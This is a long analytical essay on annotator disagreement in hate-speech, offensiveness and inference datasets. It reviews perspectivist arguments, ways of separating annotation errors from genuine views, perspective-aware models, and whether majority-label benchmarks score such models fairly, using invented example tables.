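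Finally, people can disagree because they have different values and experiences. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, expect churchgoers and others to disagree about whether "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" is religious speech, though they didn't test this. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes a study of online bullying that offers some evidence for the effect of experience. Outside annotators missed implicit references that the posts' own writers had labeled as bullying.

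### Basile's first proposition

Basile calls a task subjective if people's judgments inherently depend on something about the judges rather than on the language they are judging. On an objective task, judgments depend only on the item, so they should agree apart from a little noise. He places tasks on a scale between these extremes, with part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on) near the objective end. Labeling offensive language is near the subjective end, where he argues that all the annotators' opinions are correct. His first proposition is that when labels differ because opinions diverge, they should count equally in the gold standard.

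Kraus and Kroll consider this position extreme because some disagreement is always noise. That criticism is a little unfair to the first proposition, which covers only labels that come from diverging opinions. It is a better objection to Basile's program as a whole, because he wants researchers to score models against every individual label, including mistaken ones. His own simulation treats mistakes and opinions as separate quantities, but he gives no procedure for separating them in real data.

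The definition is also too broad. A slip made through tiredness or haste depends on the judge as much as a sincere opinion does. To conclude that everyone is correct, Basile must also assume that there is no independent fact the annotators are trying to report. That assumption is plausible for offensiveness, but it does not hold for every task on which people's backgrounds influence their answers.

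### Four hard cases

One annotator may tag "running" in "running water" as a verb form and another as an adjective. Basile attributes such inconsistencies to mistakes and to different interpretations of the rules. A year later, *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) complicated this account by citing evidence of extensive, systematic disagreement even in part-of-speech tagging. Both tags for "running" are defensible, so the disagreement need not be an error. But neither annotator has much at stake, and a convention can settle the question without excluding anyone's perspective.

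Error and ambiguity are harder to tell apart in inference tasks. In one item from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the premise gives only a lowest price. One chose contradiction, because the premise mentions cents and not dollars, and one chose entailment. Neutral fits a strict reading and contradiction fits a casual one, while entailment looks like a mistake. Such cases are common. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found 20 percent of the examples in several inference datasets significantly ambiguous. The natural remedy is to let an item have two correct labels, rather than to count all four annotators' answers equally.

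Suppose a Black writer greets a friend on Twitter with a word that would be a slur from a stranger. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Yet Bhandari reports that Black annotators are more likely than White ones to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. One group being more easily offended can't alone explain both findings.

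Outsiders who flag the greeting because they don't know how the dialect uses the word have misunderstood it, and they may be the majority. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but the average itself may reflect prejudice. Counting everyone equally would then give the misunderstanding too much weight. When someone uses the same word as an insult, its targets may know more than bystanders about how it affects people. This is an argument for keeping individual labels, but also an argument against Basile's word "equally".

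The medical case fits Basile's premise least. Suppose three of five radiologists call a shadow on a lung scan a tumor. Their training and caution influence their answers, so the task is partly subjective by his definition. But a biopsy could show that some of them are wrong. Their split is worth keeping because it measures uncertainty, and a doctor might order another test after a three-to-two vote, but the two answers are not equally valid views of whether the patient has cancer.

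### Proposals to remove the disagreement

Bowman and Dahl argue that the labels of test items should be reliably correct, because researchers pursue whatever earns points on a benchmark. They want test makers to avoid careless labels, vague guidelines and items on which people legitimately disagree. A developer whose model gains a point on the burrito question may have learned only which answer the annotators happened to prefer, and nothing about building better models.

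Bowman and Dahl object to items with legitimate disagreement because they have no clear correct label "under the relevant metric". That wording allows for changing the metric instead of the items. Their position is therefore closer to Basile's than it first appears, since they all agree that a single label can't properly score an item on which reasonable people differ.

Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman proposed in 2009 testing models only on easy items, those on which annotators largely agree. This makes sense if annotators are guessing on the hard items. Suppose the labels of 20 items in a test of 100 are coin tosses. Two models that do equally well on the other 80 will typically differ by two or three points through luck alone, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

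Basile and colleagues reply that removing disputed items loses information and hides what the task is really like. They also consider it unnecessary, because several methods for scoring models on disputed items already exist, though none is yet standard. A test limited to unanimous items would discard 57 percent of Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets. In the first invented table, it would leave six tweets on which B1 and B2 agree with everyone, so nobody could tell that they ever dissented. Reporting scores separately for agreed and disputed items would address much of the concern about noise without discarding data.

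Another option is to prevent the noise with pilot studies, training, short tasks and clear instructions, as Kraus and Kroll recommend. They would resolve disagreement only on tasks with an observable answer, such as how often a name occurs in a document, and keep it on tasks that draw on people's beliefs.

Their own study suggests how much disagreement can remain after such precautions. A company had to choose between two filters meant to stop a chatbot from answering controversial questions. The researchers trained participants with an example and a practice question, excluded six people who failed an attention check, and had the other 80 judge whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21. The filters disagreed on all 50 questions, so low agreement among participants is no surprise, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much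 noise the precautions removed.

More context does not always reduce disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect with an inference dataset whose premises are photo captions. For each of 225 hypotheses, five annotators judged whether it followed from the caption, and the same five later judged it against the photograph itself. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was not distinguishable from zero. A photograph can settle what a caption leaves open, but it also gives people more details to interpret differently. On 27 items, the annotators were unanimous both times but chose a different label after seeing the photograph.

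Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their ratings averaged about 5.4 on unanimous items and about 4.7 when they split three to two, so most of these disagreements don't look like guessing. But confident annotators can still misread an item. Riedler and colleagues chose items to cover different outcomes of the switch to photographs, and nobody judged the same version twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

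### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset makers should decide in advance whether they want disagreement. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the single view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive data, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive data.

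Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts:

| What annotators received | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

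Annotators agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, but a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions. Many datasets fall between asking for opinions and setting a rule. Their creators give annotators too little guidance to apply the same rule, then treat the answers as if everyone had applied it.

The experiment doesn't show that the disagreement in the first group was error. The annotators with detailed guidelines may have differed just as much in their personal views, but they were asked a different question. This is the most important qualification to Basile's argument, because it means that whether labelling offensiveness is subjective depends on what annotators are asked. Whether a tweet offends you is a different question from whether it breaks rule 4, and a test of rule enforcement can reasonably have one correct answer per item. Basile's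 first proposition applies when annotators were asked for their own opinions.

Under the prescriptive approach, somebody has to choose the view that the guidelines prescribe, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this may exclude marginalized people. No set of guidelines covers every case, so annotators still have to use their own judgment in some. A rule can also make annotators agree on something that hardly anybody believes. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined violence on television so strictly that their annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators agreed well with each other, but their labels were a poor match for what viewers would call violent.

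It also helps to know which rule an annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label, which prescriptive datasets rarely do. If two annotators disagree about a tweet, researchers could use this record to tell whether they followed different rules or applied the same one differently.

### Telling errors from views

The simplest check is to ask the same person again. B1 flagged seven of the ten tweets in the first invented table. Someone who flagged tweets at random, with a 70 percent chance each time, would reproduce all ten of B1's answers only about once in 450 attempts. If B1 gave the same ten answers after a few weeks, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation for them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking consistency this way instead of removing annotators who disagree with others.

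Repeating a question can't expose a stable misunderstanding, since an annotator who misread the guidelines once may misread them the same way again. A changed answer also isn't always an error. Basile and colleagues point out that answers vary with a person's state of mind, and someone torn over a tweet may honestly answer differently on different days.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also asked their four annotators to explain their labels, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation. The majority therefore can't overrule a dissenter who stands by their explanation.

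By this standard, about 15 percent of the distinct labels (129 of 878) were errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and the items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so much of the disagreement remained after annotators had a chance to withdraw their mistakes. The share of errors may not be typical, though, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection chosen for disagreement. Some annotators could also have abandoned a defensible reading because other people's explanations persuaded them.

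They also tried a stricter test, in which at least two of the other three annotators had to accept an explanation. It left 642 labels and raised alpha to 0.69. Agreement is bound to rise when annotators can reject each other's unpopular labels, and the method brings back a form of majority rule. But it is more tolerant than an ordinary vote, because people can accept a reason for a label they wouldn't choose. In the newspaper example, the contradiction label is an error under the first test because the annotator who chose it withdrew it, but it is valid under the second because two colleagues who had chosen other labels found the explanation sensible.

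*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyzes the same data with a statistical model of measurement error. Because the annotators judged the items in two rounds, the model can estimate how difficult each item is and how consistently annotators differ from one another.

### The polarization index

Most existing datasets don't include annotators' explanations, which are expensive to collect. *Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) uses an index that can be calculated from the votes alone. It is high when annotators agree within their groups but the groups disagree with each other.

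For yes-or-no labels, agreement among n people is a = ((yes − no) / n)². It equals 1 if they are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. With two groups, the polarization of an item is

P = (a of group 1 + a of group 2) / 2 × (1 − a of everyone together).

In the first invented table, B1 and B2 flagged tweet 7 and the three A annotators did not. Agreement is 1 within each group and ((2 − 3) / 5)² = 0.04 among all five people, so P = 1 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.96. In the second table, only A1 and A2 flagged tweet 7. Agreement is 0.11 in the A group and 1 in the B group, so P = 0.56 × 0.96 = 0.53. Averaged over the four disputed tweets, the index is 0.96 in the first table and 0.29 in the second, although the two tables have identical soft labels.

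If nothing is known about the annotators, Akhtar and colleagues try every division into two groups and keep the one with the highest average. This search returns two groups even when the division is meaningless. Five people can form two groups in 15 ways. In the second table, where the dissenters change from tweet to tweet, the best division scores 0.54 instead of 0.29. That division puts one person against four, since a group of one always agrees with itself.

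Recruiting annotators from known groups avoids this problem. For their 2021 dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit, Akhtar and colleagues recruited immigrants and Muslims, whom many of the tweets targeted, along with annotators from other backgrounds.

Even when the groups are known, a high score doesn't show whether annotators in a group share a view or a misreading. The index also doesn't determine what to do with a polarized item. *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2019) first used it to reduce the influence of polarizing tweets on training, and the classifier improved. Basile later wanted to preserve such disagreement.

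Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, used a different measure of polarization on four datasets about toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. Gender and race consistently explained part of the polarization. But in the two datasets with five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the researchers grouped the annotators. The researchers suspect that people who share the relevant view were missing from those small panels.

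### What perspectivism takes for granted

Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, object that much of this work assumes demographic groups can explain disagreement. On one hate speech task, age, gender, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement well. On another, information about people's social media use and their opinions about toxic content online greatly improved predictions. Some causes of disagreement would not appear on any standard questionnaire. For example, Venezuelan workers labeling images made apparent errors because the Spanish translations of some English words cover slightly different objects.

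They also point out that perspectivists rarely state how much disagreement they will accept. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". For hate speech the boundary is much harder to draw, and leaving it unstated makes it hard to challenge. The same is true of the weight each annotator receives. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labeling, which suits a community setting its own norms, to "expert-driven" labeling, which suits medicine. They count lived experience as expertise, so the targets of a slur might have more say than bystanders. Basile's equal weighting falls within that range, and dataset makers who adopt it need to explain why it suits their task.

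## What perspective-aware models predict

Researchers call several different kinds of model "perspective-aware". Some learn from every annotator's judgment but still output one label per item, so a single-label test can compare their output directly with the majority label. Others predict a label for each person, and evaluators have to merge those predictions before running the test. Whether such a test is fair therefore depends partly on what the model outputs.

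*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works and sorts models by whether they predict a consensus, each annotator's label, each group's label or the spread of labels. The table below applies a similar division to tweet 7 from the first invented table. B1 and B2 flagged the tweet as offensive and A1, A2 and A3 did not, so the majority label is N.

| What the model predicts | Perfect output for tweet 7 | Single label after a vote |
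|---|---|---|
| One label that includes minority views | O | O |
| A label for each group | A group N, B group O | None, because the groups tie |
| Label shares | O 0.4, N 0.6 | N |
| A label for each person | A1 N, A2 N, A3 N, B1 O, B2 O | N |

### One label that includes minority views

In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) built an early model of this kind, called "Inclusive". They split the annotators into two groups with the polarization index. They took a majority vote within each group to get two sets of labels for the same tweets, then trained a separate copy of BERT on each set. The inclusive classifier flags a tweet if either copy does.

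They compared it with a baseline, a copy of BERT trained on the majority labels of all annotators:

| Dataset | Precision, baseline → inclusive | Recall, baseline → inclusive | F1, baseline → inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.812 → 0.665 | 0.711 → 0.939 | 0.756 → 0.778 |
| Racism | 0.852 → 0.532 | 0.194 → 0.612 | 0.312 → 0.542 |
| Homophobia | 0.415 → 0.302 | 0.231 → 0.502 | 0.273 → 0.367 |

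F1 rose on all three datasets, but this is weak evidence that the classifier captured minority views. As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, a rule that gives a positive label whenever either copy does favors positive answers by construction, and that alone would help a baseline that misses most racist tweets. The racism test set also had only about 20 racist tweets, because the full dataset contains just 100.

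It's also doubtful that the two groups in the racism data held distinct views. Agreement within them was 0.22 and 0.25, compared with 0.23 among all the annotators. If the search had found two coherent perspectives, people should have agreed more within their own group. A comparison with randomly chosen groups would have shown how much of the gain came from the division and how much from the "either" rule.

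The inclusive classifier outputs one label, so its output doesn't need to be merged before scoring. But the test doesn't account for which group's copy flagged a tweet. If only the minority's copy flags a tweet that the minority did find offensive, the prediction still counts as a false positive.

### A label for each group

Researchers can also keep the predictions of the two copies of BERT separate. This makes more sense when the groups are known in advance, as in the 2021 Brexit data of Akhtar and colleagues. Three immigrants of Muslim background and three researchers with a Western background labeled that data. Their agreement on hate speech (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.58 among the immigrants and 0.43 among the researchers, but only 0.35 among all six. These groups were therefore more coherent than those in the racism data, although they also differed in annotation experience.

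One tweet described a refugee as a murdering savage. All three immigrants called it hate speech and none of the researchers did, so a vote among the six has no majority.

The classifier trained on the immigrants' labels had an F1 of 0.736 for hate speech, against 0.684 for the baseline and 0.514 for the classifier trained on the researchers' labels. But Akhtar and colleagues scored all of them on the same fixed test set, so the scores don't measure how well each classifier predicted its own group's judgments, which is the purpose of a group model. The test set was also small (15 percent of 1,120 tweets), and fewer than one tweet in ten was hate speech.

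The clusters of annotators in *Beyond Majority Voting* can serve as groups when nothing is known about people's backgrounds. The method predicts labels for each cluster and merges these predictions only at the end. It did better than both models trained on majority labels and models of individual annotators, and it required less training than one model per person.

To score group predictions against a single label, researchers must either pick one group or combine them all, which means choosing how to weight them. If each group gets one vote, tweet 7 is a tie, and if groups are weighted by size, the A group determines the label of every disputed tweet in that table.

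### Label shares

A model can also predict what share of annotators would choose each label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes the standard training method, which uses these shares, called the soft label, as the target. For each item, the model outputs a probability q for every label, and training minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ p log q, where p is the share of annotators who chose that label.

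For tweet 7, the share of "offensive" votes is 0.4. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.1, the loss is −0.4 ln 0.1 − 0.6 ln 0.9 = 0.98. If it gives 0.4, the loss is 0.67, the lowest possible value. Training on the majority label instead favors the overconfident prediction. The loss is then −ln of the probability given to "not offensive", which is 0.51 when the model gives "offensive" the correct share of 0.4 and only 0.11 when it gives 0.1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found the same pattern on real data. On disputed items, models trained on soft labels matched the spread of human answers, while those trained on single labels put nearly all the probability on one answer.

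Researchers can get a similar result without computing shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* also tests a method that picks one of each item's annotator labels at random on every pass through the data. The label picked for tweet 7 would be "offensive" 40 percent of the time, so on average the model receives the same correction as it would from the soft label.

Training on soft labels can improve a model's score even on a single-label test. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) scored models that classify handwritten digits against the most common human label. On ambiguous digits, models trained on soft labels were 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points more accurate than models trained on majority labels.

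Such a test still keeps only the label with the largest predicted share. A model that gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.51 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.99. Even a perfect model of this kind would produce identical output for the two invented tables.

### A label for each person

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, modeled every annotator separately. One of their datasets was the hate speech data described earlier, with 18 annotators and about three labels per post. Their most successful version, a multi-task model, works like this:

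1. BERT turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. All annotators share this part, the encoder.
2. Each annotator has a small output layer of their own, which uses the numbers to predict whether that person would call the post hate speech.
3. In training, the method compares the predictions with the labels that exist and skips the empty cells of the annotation table.
4. The errors adjust the layers of the people who labeled the post, and also the shared encoder. Predictions for one annotator therefore benefit from posts that only others labeled.

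Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary classifier by taking a majority vote of its 18 predicted labels. The vote had an F1 of 59.5 percent against the annotators' majority label, compared with 57.3 for BERT trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models, one per annotator, reached only 53.5 and took about seven times as long to train.

The model had no list of who had labeled each post, so its predicted majority came from 18 simulated people, while the real majority came from the three or so who had labeled the post. Two of three annotators called "At this point, nobody gives a shit!" hate speech, while the model predicted that eight of the 18 would. This counted as an error, even though nobody knows how the other 15 would have voted. A model that predicted all 18 people perfectly could still be marked wrong in this way.

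Results on the emotion data were weaker. With all 82 annotators, the multi-task model beat the baseline on only two of six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 training labels, the model beat the baseline on four, but the ranges of scores still overlapped. Some annotators had never marked a particular emotion in the training data, so their output layers had no positive examples of it.

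Voting also discards useful information about how much the predictions disagree. In the hate speech data, the amount of disagreement among the 18 predictions tracked disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. A platform could use that measure to send divisive posts to a human moderator.

Separate output layers are impractical for thousands of annotators with a few labels each. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 people. Instead of a layer, each person has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns from that person's ratings. Each demographic group also has one. The model combines both kinds of embedding with a comment's text to predict how a given person would rate it.

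The user then decides whose predicted ratings count by filling the seats of a jury of twelve. For example, someone who runs a forum for women might reserve eight seats for women. The program fills many such juries with real annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as its verdict. It also shows how often the juries disagreed and finds the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict.

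Gordon and colleagues compared the predictions with each person's real ratings. The average error was 0.90 points for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment, 0.81 for a version of their model that knew only people's groups, and 0.61 for the full model. Information about groups therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The standard model's errors were also uneven, averaging 0.83 points for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The full model reduced these to 0.62 and 0.65.

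They also asked content moderators to design juries. The 16 whose juries they could analyze chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as juries matching the dataset's make-up would have had. Munir and colleagues' figure of 14 percent of verdicts changing comes from this experiment. The experiment shows that a jury's make-up affects verdicts, but it doesn't show which make-up is right, and whoever runs the system still has to choose.

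To test their system against averaged labels, Gordon and colleagues had to fix the jury, although the system's purpose is to let users choose it. They took 550 comments that ten people had rated and predicted the average rating of those same ten. The error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

### Adding identity or demographics to the input

More recent systems often replace such purpose-built networks with a large language model and include a description of the annotator in its input. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of description, an arbitrary ID number and a list of the person's race, age, gender and education. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people across five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and sentiment.

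For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions on new texts, but ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators not in the training data, neither demographics nor ID numbers did noticeably better than the text alone.

If the model had learned how age or race relates to people's judgments, demographics should have helped it predict new people's judgments too. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits. If only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree labeled the data, those traits identify her just as an ID number would, and the model learns her habits.

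This agrees with a 2023 study by Orlikowski and others, which Xu and Jurgens cite as finding that modeling demographics may bring only limited gains. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual will do from their group's average.

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In three datasets on offensive or unsafe language, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in people's labels for the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

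Demographic information that barely improves predictions of one person's answer can greatly improve predictions of an average. Suppose that 40 percent of people find a post offensive, and that demographic information improves a model's estimate of that share from 0.5 to 0.4. One person's yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which no estimate of the share can remove, so the expected squared error for one person falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. One of the datasets has 81 labels per item. If 81 people answer independently, the variance of their average is 0.24/81, or about 0.003, and the expected squared error falls from about 0.013 to 0.003.

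When Wang and colleagues prompted language models to reason about how an annotator's background might affect their reaction, balanced accuracy for individuals hardly changed (0.587 without demographics, 0.588 with them), but the squared error for the whole population's average fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

Part of that fall may have a simpler cause. A model that receives only the post has the same input for every person, so the average of its yes-or-no answers will tend to be close to 0 or 1. Almost any variation in its answers from person to person would then reduce the error on disputed posts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models' direct estimates of the population's average also became more accurate.

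Describing people by their demographics also risks stereotyping them. Orlikowski and colleagues cite studies in which language models caricatured social groups when simulating their members, and Xu and Jurgens add that the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the choice of model. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that most people would accept a post but that a Japanese annotator would find it offensive because the topic is historically sensitive. The prediction was correct, but the same reasoning would give the same answer for anyone with that profile, including people who don't mind the post.

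Language models are better suited to estimating a group's average opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that under some common conditions, models do this more accurately than human annotators, even those who belong to the group. They attribute this to statistical properties such as the models' low variance, not to lived experience. Such a model could supply a group's label, or the share of members who would choose each label, but would be a poor substitute for a particular member's judgment.

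### Learning from a person's earlier labels

A person's previous answers are a better guide to their next one. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which even a few labels per person, on highly controversial items, were enough to beat a general model by a wide margin. This approach is convenient with language models because the prompt can include the earlier labels. The top two systems in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition both included them.

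Sorensen and Choi (2025) built the winning system, Opt-ICL, on a language model with 12 billion parameters (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*). They first trained the model on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain, and then on the competition's own data. Each prompt gives the task, the rater's demographics, as many of the rater's earlier items and labels as fit (typically between 16 and 35), and finally the new item. The system then calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible label.

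Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one task, raters scored how closely two questions paraphrased each other, from −5 to 5. The full system was off by about 1.2 points on average. Without demographics the error stayed at about 1.2, but with only one earlier label in the prompt it rose to 2.2. In an irony task, the error rate was 28.9 percent for the full system, 29.5 without demographics and 30.5 with one earlier label. The irony result is more reliable because it comes from thousands of test items and hundreds of raters, while the paraphrase task had 50 items and four raters.

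The runner-up, DeMeVa, needed no training. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave existing models, including GPT-4o, ten examples of a person's earlier labels. They compared two ways of choosing the examples. One picked items similar to the new item but not too similar to each other, and the other picked items that reflected how often the person used each label. The difference in results was small. The team left out demographic information because the datasets contained too little of it.

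The models learned individual raters' habits well. One rater in the paraphrase task often chose 0 for unrelated questions where others chose negative numbers, and the models reproduced this for that rater but not for the two who rarely used 0. But a habit of using the scale in a certain way isn't necessarily a different view of the questions, so a model can predict a person's labels accurately without capturing anything a perspectivist would want to preserve.

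Ignatev and colleagues also found that the models often predicted unanimity where people had disagreed. In one exchange, a user recalls when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic, although it looks like a plain question. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Both systems also made predictions only for people whose earlier labels they had, so neither can represent someone who has never labeled anything.

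Both systems can turn their predictions for individuals into a predicted share of annotators choosing each label. Opt-ICL averages the probabilities for everyone who judged an item. In some tasks, it also includes its best single guess for each person in the average. When the competition requires one person's label, Opt-ICL chooses the most probable answer to a yes-or-no question and the median on a rating scale. A majority-label test would require a vote among the predicted labels, which discards the system's uncertainty about each person and its prediction of who would dissent.

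## The argument that majority-label tests are unfair to perspective-aware models

Basile accepts that a perspective-aware model may do well on a standard benchmark. His complaint is that when the test labels come from a majority vote, the score isn't fair to the several perspectives the model represents. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. On a highly subjective task, annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken, and their judgments deserve equal consideration.
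2. Researchers build perspective-aware models to represent several of these judgments, and not only the most common one.
3. A majority-label test set has one label per item, so it omits the judgments that lost the vote.
4. To score a model on such a test set, researchers need a single answer from it for each item.
5. The model therefore gets no credit for representing the omitted judgments, which makes the test unfair.
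6. A test set with every individual judgment allows a fair evaluation of all the perspectives it contains.
7. Researchers should therefore test models of highly subjective phenomena on unaggregated benchmarks.

Step 7, Basile's third proposition, covers more than the earlier steps, which concern only perspective-aware models. An ordinary classifier that labels posts as hateful or not also models a highly subjective phenomenon, even if nobody designed it to represent more than one view. To cover such classifiers, Basile needs a further assumption, such as that every model of a highly subjective phenomenon ought to represent several views, or that researchers need a common test for comparing the two kinds of model.

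The practice he criticized is still common. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, which found that most perspectivist papers still scored their models against aggregated labels. They think the deeper problem is that models usually produce one output, and researchers can measure its quality only by how close it is to the aggregated label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also scores its merged predictions against the majority label. The Learning with Disagreements competitions are an exception. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a track of the 2025 competition that compares the prediction for each annotator with the label that person gave.

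### Three meanings of "fair"

In one sense, a test is fair if its score measures what the model is for. Psychologists call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The paper treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent that phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

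A test of a perspective-aware hate speech model should measure how well the model predicts different people's judgments of posts. Agreement with the majority label instead measures how well it predicts the outcome of a vote. Steps 3 to 5 of Basile's argument need "fair" to mean only that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Benchmarks in other areas are also often weakly linked to their purpose. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 53 percent offered evidence of validity.

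"Fair" can also mean that every annotator's judgment counts. Step 1 relies on this sense, as does step 6 when it calls a test fair to all the perspectives in the data. But a test could be valid without being fair in this sense, for example if it measured how well a model predicts doctors' judgments and ignored everyone else's. Whose judgments should count is a moral or political question, and researchers often leave it open. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report differences in accuracy between groups without specifying what result would be fair.

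Finally, a test can be fair in the sense that it compares competing models on equal terms. Basile would need this sense of fairness to extend step 7 to ordinary classifiers. A majority-label test favors a classifier trained on majority labels, because researchers can score its output directly but must first merge the output of a model that predicts each person's label. A test on individual judgments favors the model that predicts each person's label, because an ordinary classifier has no information about the annotators and can only give them all the same label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues omitted their ordinary classifier when they scored models on individual labels. They could have included it by treating its one label as a prediction for every annotator, which would have shown how much the other models gained from telling annotators apart.

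The argument from validity is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on the belief that all annotators deserve equal weight.

### Two models and ten tweets

Tables 1 and 2, which show invented labels from five annotators on ten tweets, have identical majority labels. In Table 1, B1 and B2 dissent together on tweets 7 to 10, while in Table 2 the dissenters change from tweet to tweet. Suppose researchers want to compare two models on these tweets.

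Model C (for "consensus") predicts the majority label for everyone. Model V (for "varied") predicts everyone's label correctly on the six unanimous tweets. On tweets 7 to 10, it predicts that B1 and B2 will find all four offensive, A1 will find only tweet 7 offensive, and the others will find none offensive.

| Test labels | Model C | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, Table 1 or Table 2 | 100% | 90% |
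| Individual judgments, Table 1 | 84% | 98% |
| Individual judgments, Table 2 | 84% | 78% |

Model C matches the majority label on all ten tweets. A majority vote among Model V's predictions matches it on nine, missing tweet 7, where the vote is three to two for "offensive". Each table contains 50 individual judgments, eight of them dissents. Model C gets all eight dissents wrong in each table. Model V makes only one mistake in Table 1, on A1's judgment of tweet 7. In Table 2 it makes eleven, because it predicts dissent from the wrong people.

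Model V therefore represents the annotators better if Table 1 is true, and Model C does if Table 2 is true. But the majority labels are the same in both cases, so each model's score against them must also be the same, whether the score is accuracy, F1 or a more sophisticated formula. The majority labels alone therefore can't show which model represents the annotators better.

This result doesn't depend on step 4, the need for a single answer. If researchers compared all 50 of Model V's predictions with the majority labels without first merging the predictions, Model V would score 82 percent and Model C 100 percent, again whichever table is true. The problem is what the test set leaves out, although Basile gives some importance to the model being "forced to produce one single label". Soft labels would not show which table is true either, because they are the same in both tables.

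A majority-label score could still be a good substitute for a score on individual judgments if the two usually ranked models in the same order. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains this idea, called convergent validity, using mathematics benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, a model's scores on them should converge to some degree. In Table 2, the majority labels and the individual judgments both put Model C first, but in Table 1 they rank the models in opposite orders. To find out which case applies to their own test, researchers need to collect or keep individual judgments for at least a sample of the items. The example proves that majority labels can mislead, but finding out how often they do requires real data.

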